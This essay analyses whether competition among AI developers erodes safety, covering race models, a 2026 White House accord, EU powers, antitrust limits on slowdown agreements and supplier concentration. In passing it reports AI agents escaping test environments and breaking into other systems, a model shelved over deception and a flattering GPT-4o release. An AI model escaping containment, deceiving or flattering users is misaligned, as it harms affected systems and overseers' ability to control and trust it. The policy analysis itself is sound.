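Nobody can observe how Anthropic or OpenAI would behave without rivals. Without them, Anthropic would still have been unable to protect its models against the most capable governments and would still have had trouble measuring dangerous capabilities, so it might have dropped the pause anyway. But it would not have feared that a less careful company would take over, and it might have been content to stop for a year.

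The models also became much more capable during these years, which raised the profit from releasing them, the danger of doing so and the cost of adequate safeguards while competition was increasing. A company can easily promise to pause when no model is close to the threshold, but once one is, it has a reason to reconsider even if it has no competitors. Conversely, OpenAI may have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra only because models had become dangerous enough for deception to matter, not because the company had become more careful.

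Companies' own explanations are only weak evidence of why they acted. They know their reasons better than anyone else does, but blaming rivals is a convenient excuse for a decision that also makes money. OpenAI attributed its shorter tests to efficiency, which is convenient in a different way. Neither company is likely to say that it simply wanted to earn more.

Outsiders also see only what companies disclose or employees leak. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before the company confirmed it, and Anthropic's restraint in 2022 became widely known only later. Companies may have delayed other releases or skipped other tests without the public knowing. It isn't clear which is more common, so the public record could make competition look either worse or better than it is.

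These cases fit the distinction between harms that customers notice and harms that fall on others. The promises that Anthropic and OpenAI made conditional on what rivals do concern catastrophes, such as attacks with biological weapons, whose victims would mostly not be their customers. The faults that led OpenAI to shelve one model and withdraw another affected its own users. But these are only a few cases from two companies, and a different selection might not fit.

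### What data would help

The most useful data would be a record of every major release, including cancelled ones. For each, the company would report when the model was ready to test, how long testing took, how many staff hours and how much computing power it used, and which problems the company knew about at launch. Researchers could then examine how testing varied with the gap to the nearest rival, measured by the difference in performance or the time since the rival's last release.

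If competition erodes safety, a company should test its models less when a rival has just overtaken it than when it has a comfortable lead. Comparing each company with itself over time would rule out permanent differences between companies, such as how cautious they are. Researchers would still have to account for how capable and how new each model was. Surprise releases by rivals, such as ChatGPT, would be the most informative cases because a company could not have planned its tests around them.

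Even with complete records, it would take time to tell whether competition shortens testing. Suppose the leading developers make 30 major releases a year, half of them under close competition, and testing times typically vary by three weeks for other reasons. If competition cut testing by two weeks, one year of data would probably be too little to distinguish the effect from chance, but two years might be enough.

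Testing time also measures only effort. To find out whether less testing made products less safe, researchers would need to count the serious faults that appeared after each release and identify which ones longer testing could have caught. The flattering behavior of one version of GPT-4o would count as such a fault, since some testers had noticed something was wrong before its release.

Experiments could fill part of the gap sooner. A new version of the race game could assign some players no rival and others one, two or four, while keeping the rewards for safe and unsafe choices as similar as possible. It could also make unsafe choices harm bystanders and let a losing player's technology cause harm too. The game would not show what OpenAI's board would do, but it would vary the number of competitors, which neither existing experiment did cleanly.

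## Can AI suppliers compete without cutting safety?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause in AI development if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but thought such a deal would be very hard to enforce. Companies can therefore race even though each would prefer that nobody did. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask what it would take for two such rivals to stop.

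### When rivals can see each other stop

In the model, two firms improve their technology at the same speed, and each chooses when to stop for good. A firm's profit rises as its own technology improves and falls as its rival's does. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits, but it can happen only while at least one firm is still advancing the frontier.

While the danger is low, a firm keeps racing regardless of what its rival does. Beyond a certain point, it would rather stop, provided its rival stops too. If each firm immediately sees what the other does, neither goes past that point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will also stop. The rival, then alone in the race, would also find the extra profit too small to justify the danger.

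Competition still leads firms to develop the technology further than they otherwise would. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, development raises a firm's profit at a rate of 30 percent a year by improving its product, and a further 50 percent a year by taking business from an equally advanced rival. The hazard, or rate of disaster, starts at 0.2 a year and grows. The firms may continue until the hazard reaches 0.8, after about three and a half years. If they couldn't take business from each other, they would stop at 0.3, after about one year.

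### Slow news and distrust

Stopping is harder if a rival takes time to notice. Until the rival notices, the firm that stopped falls behind and is still exposed to the danger. If the delay is long enough, both firms may race forever, which makes a disaster certain.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm might face a "crazy" rival that never stops. The table uses their formulas and one of their numerical examples. The hazard in that example is 1 a year, which means a 63 percent chance of disaster in the first year. Trust is the probability that the rival is rational.

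| Average time to notice that a rival has stopped | Neither firm ever stops if trust is below | A rational firm is willing to stop first if trust is above |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 6.9% | 30.1% |
| 2 years | 8.7% | 17.4% |
| 1 year | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 6 months | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| None | 4.7% | 4.7% |

Between the two levels of trust, rational firms may either stop together or race forever, depending on what they expect of each other.

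More transparency can at first make it harder for firms to stop. Suppose trust is 8 percent. If each firm needs four years to confirm that the other has stopped, two rational firms can stop together. If confirmation takes one or two years, they can't, because each would rather keep going until it has that confirmation. If it takes six months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a rational rival will follow soon enough.

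The required trust is low here only because the danger is extreme. If the hazard were 0.6 a year, firms with a two-year delay would need trust of about 38 percent.

A rational rival may also keep racing because it believes the danger is small, as some AI developers do. More rivals make this problem worse. If each of four rivals independently has a 90 percent chance of being willing to stop, the chance that all four are willing is only 66 percent.

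The model assumes that AI systems pose no danger once development ends. Fudenberg and Koh find that if existing systems remained dangerous, a higher background risk would prolong the race, because firms would have less future profit to protect.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same two economists, models firms that can slow down, pause and start again. Safety research advances at a steady speed, g, a fraction of the fastest speed at which AI can advance. Disaster is possible only when the leading firm gets ahead of safety research. Firms can race, or they can *pace* themselves by advancing no faster than safety research.

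The result depends on how hazardous racing is. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's progress reduces that profit.

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting pacing is not. Both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together.
- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
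- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not. A firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival kept racing.

When α is 2, β is 1 and safety research moves at half of AI's top speed, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. They fall to 0.1 and 0.2 if safety research moves at 90 percent of AI's top speed. Firms give up less by waiting for safety research when it moves faster, so restraint becomes possible at much lower levels of danger.

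A voluntary agreement could be useful in the middle range, where neither firm wants to race if it expects the other to pace. A credible promise might be enough to move both from the racing equilibrium to the pacing one. Below the middle range, a promise without penalties would fail because each firm would gain by breaking it.

Secret development makes such promises harder to keep. If companies see only each other's released models, one can build a lead internally before the others respond. In the middle range, pacing lasts only if the delay before they respond is short enough. With the numbers above and a constant hazard, firms can tolerate a delay about seven times as long when the hazard is 0.9 as when it is 0.6. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, inside companies to shorten the delay. In this model, learning of a rival's progress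 sooner always helps, because each firm knows the other is rational. If companies doubt that their rivals would ever slow down, moderately better monitoring might only encourage them to wait and see.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, which sells chips to the others. Gan describes four layers of protection that each company agreed to put in place:

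- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. But according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord is voluntary. It has no penalties, sets no limit on the speed of development and doesn't require companies to publish their audit results. Its text leaves open whether the commitments should later become law.

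Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended the accord as a way to build public confidence that AI works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Basu (2026) summarized its terms less favorably as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because a company still gains just as much by getting ahead. In his model, audits can reduce risk by making companies do more or better safety research, but companies use part of the added safety to go faster. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and companies kept to their original speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But companies would respond by raising capability research from 50 to 61 percent of their computing power, which would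 bring the chance back up to 66 percent.

One company's promise to slow down would also achieve little. Suppose one of Gan's three developers adopted the very slow pace that would be best for all three jointly. Its rivals would reduce the share of their computing power they use for research only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would be 57 percent, compared with 6 percent if all three adopted that pace.

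The audits may still be useful despite these results, since Gan's model leaves out how well they work. An auditor might find a dangerous flaw that the company missed or wanted to ignore. But if companies choose and pay their own auditors, they may pick lenient ones. Audits would help more if their results were public, because deployers could then reward the safer supplier.

### Making it less valuable to be first

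Another approach is to reduce the reward for winning. In Gan's baseline, half of the value at stake goes to the developer that wins commercial leadership. If that share were a quarter, racing developers would put only 8 percent of their computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 49 percent. Gan finds a smaller improvement, to 54 percent, from making every developer spend five times as much on safety.

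Companies could reduce the reward for winning by promising in advance to share extremely large profits, as supporters of a windfall clause propose. Large customers could also divide their contracts between suppliers.

Governments can make it easier for customers to switch suppliers. The EU's Data Act requires cloud companies to help customers switch and, from January 2027, bans charges for switching. Easier switching could shrink the first-mover advantage enough to stop suppliers from releasing too early, and would make a second supplier more useful as a backup.

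But customers who can switch suppliers easily may also leave for a slightly more capable model, which gives suppliers a reason to hurry the next one. Easier switching is therefore most likely to improve safety when customers can judge how safe each model is.

### Rules that bind every supplier

When a rule applies to every supplier, a careful company no longer has to fear losing business to a careless one. Suppliers can therefore benefit from a rule that restricts them, as in the earlier release example, where both would earn more if a law made them wait.

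*Liability* lets the supplier choose the timing but makes it pay for more of the harm. It works best for harms that a court can trace and the supplier can afford to compensate. The right amount of liability also depends on how much customers benefit, as Choi and colleagues' liability formula shows. Damages are no use for the worst catastrophes, which may leave no survivors to collect them.

American nuclear operators share the cost of very large accidents. Under the Price–Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the responsible operator's insurance covers, the operators of other commercial reactors must contribute. A similar fund for AI would give suppliers a reason to monitor each other's safety. But it could also make a supplier less cautious, since others would pay part of its bill, so the fund would need inspections or higher contributions from riskier companies.

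*Minimum standards with outside testing* can prevent harm rather than compensate for it afterwards. They also cover harms that customers don't see or don't suffer, but a regulator has to know what to test for. The rules have to apply to suppliers as well as deployers, because Laufer and colleagues found that a weak standard for deployers alone can lead suppliers to do less about safety.

*A common limit on pace* slows the race directly. It gives safety research more time, but customers wait longer for useful products, and someone has to detect companies that secretly break it. A national limit would not bind foreign developers. Limits make most sense for a few of the most capable models, where a mistake could harm people who never used them. Limiting the release of ordinary chatbots would cause similar delays for much less benefit.

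The United States has mostly relied on voluntary measures. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, an order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 created a voluntary review of the most advanced models before release, so a company in a hurry can decline it.

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites a version with 1,386 signatures. The letter asked for the means to slow down, not an immediate pause. Tools that let companies and governments check each other's progress would address the problem of secret development.

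In November, Amodei went further in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies, and would let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

A company that adopted the proposed wait alone would risk losing its lead, since leads in AI often last only a few months. If every company had to wait, none would lose its position, so the companies already in front would stay there. This is one reason critics suspect those companies' motives.

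David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry instead of the public. Sacks's concern is reasonable because the costs of testing and paperwork fall most heavily on small companies. A $50 million annual cost is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that brings in $50 billion, but half for one that brings in $100 million.

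A rule that benefits large companies can still make the public safer. One way to tell whether a rule does this or mainly protects existing suppliers is to look at what triggers it. A rule that applies only to models with dangerous capabilities leaves most small companies alone, while requiring every AI company to buy an expensive licence makes it harder for new ones to compete. Exempting every small company would go too far, because a small company can also release a dangerous model.

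The European Commission has had binding powers over general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate the models, restrict their sale and fine their suppliers, The Next Web reported that month. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. A fine of that size could deter a shortcut worth €100 million if the chance of having to pay it were greater than one in six. If the shortcut were worth €1 billion, the fine would not be enough, but the threat of losing access to the European market might be.

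It is less clear how far the law applies to unreleased models. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic after AI agents escaped from test environments and broke into other systems. According to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that an exemption for research covers such testing. If they are right, the EU could have much less control over companies' internal race to build models than over what they sell.

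### When is an agreement to slow down illegal?

Competition law can restrict agreements between AI companies to protect safety. US antitrust law lets a company delay its own model for as long as it likes, but it can forbid rivals from agreeing to delay, because customers then can't turn to a competitor that hasn't delayed.

Courts treat some agreements, such as those that fix prices, as illegal without examining their effects in detail. They judge most others under the *rule of reason*, asking whether the agreement harms competition more than it helps. An agreement to use a shared test for dangerous capabilities has a good chance of being upheld under this rule. An agreement to release no new models until June would be much harder to defend, because it limits what customers can buy.

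In September 2026, subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. They claim it harmed paying customers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They also argue that most of the coordination happened on 12 September, according to *For once, Big Tech agreed on something* (2026). That day, Amodei published an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown, and Hassabis, Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed. The plaintiffs also cite the employees' letter from July.

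Public support for the same idea doesn't by itself prove an agreement, because American courts generally want evidence that companies made a commitment to each other, beyond similar behavior. A precise promise with monitoring would give an AI company's rivals more reason to trust it than a vague statement of support, but the promise would also be more likely to count as collusion.

Such an agreement may be illegal even if there is a good safety reason for it. The National Society of Professional Engineers once barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. This resembles the argument that competition makes AI companies cut safety. The Supreme Court rejected the defence in 1978, holding that Congress, not the engineers, should decide whether competition was harmful.

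Companies can also use technical cooperation to provide less protection. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. AI companies that meet to set safety standards could similarly agree to keep them low.

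AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. As the headline indicates, the administration saw the request as an attempt to keep out competitors. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse and proposed a structure for safety talks instead.

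Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many wanted clearer guidance from regulators. The Chamber is a business lobby and didn't name the experts, so their answers are a range of informed opinions rather than a representative survey. One suggested using an organisation that sets industry standards. Another thought the leading developers had shown they couldn't be trusted to act on safety, and preferred regulation in advance.

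In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller likewise argues that companies already have considerable room for joint safety work. For example, they can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. The letter reassures the companies, but customers can still sue. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts judge qualifying joint research by the rule of reason, and registered ventures that lose a case pay for the actual harm rather than triple that amount.

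An exemption from Congress could protect companies from private lawsuits too, but it might also protect agreements that have little to do with safety. A narrow exemption could cover only the most capable models, expire after a few years, require public records and exclude any discussion of prices or customers.

If the government sets the limit itself, companies can obey it without an agreement with each other, and American law generally allows them to lobby for it together. Informal approval from officials doesn't exempt an agreement between companies from antitrust law. In 1940 the Supreme Court refused to excuse oil companies that had propped up petrol prices, although they argued that federal officials had known and approved. The White House accord therefore doesn't give companies legal permission to agree on a slowdown. Gan notes that the signatories' regular meetings may raise antitrust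 concerns, even though their commitments don't deal with speed.

### Would fewer suppliers be safer?

Governments could also try to make the race less intense by allowing mergers or supporting one national developer. The next table compares the predicted danger of a race with two benefits of competition.

| Number of suppliers | Chance of catastrophe, Gan | Chance of catastrophe, Polborn | Chance that all fail in a year | Price |
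|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 0% | 10% | $60 |
| 2 | 53% | 42% | 1% | $47 |
| 3 | 75% | 39% | 0.1% | $40 |
| 5 | 81% | 32% | 0.001% | $33 |

The fourth column assumes that each supplier has an independent 10 percent chance of a serious failure. The prices come from a standard model in which rivals choose how much to sell, the most any customer would pay is $100, and each unit costs $20 to supply. The columns rest on different assumptions, so they can't be added up to find the best number of suppliers.

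A merger that leaves several rivals does little to improve safety. Going from five suppliers to three reduces the danger by only six percentage points in Gan's model and raises it in Polborn's. In both models, safety improves greatly only when a single developer remains, but then prices are highest and deployers have no alternative during an outage.

Even a national monopoly might not end the race, since it would still compete with foreign developers such as DeepSeek. It could also be careless if it paid for too little of the harm it caused, or if it expected the government to rescue it after a failure.

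A single supplier would also concentrate power. In the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, each side could walk away because OpenAI was available. With only one supplier, either the company could have dictated how the military used AI, or the government would have had a much stronger reason to force it to comply. Whoever controlled that company could also decide which businesses, political groups or countries had access to the best models. If the company claimed that a safeguard was impossible or too expensive, regulators would have no rival to compare it with.

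One compromise would be to combine the most dangerous research while several companies keep selling products. OpenAI adopted a voluntary version of this idea in its 2018 charter, promising to stop competing with and start assisting another project if it shared OpenAI's values, cared about safety and came close to building AGI first. The promise remains untested, and OpenAI would judge whether a rival qualifies.

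If AI suppliers shared their research, they would lose much of the reward for developing a model first, but they could still compete on price and service. They could also run the same model in different data centres, so customers could switch suppliers during an outage. But any flaw in the shared model would be in every supplier's product, and a bank that bought from two suppliers could not avoid the flaw by switching between them.
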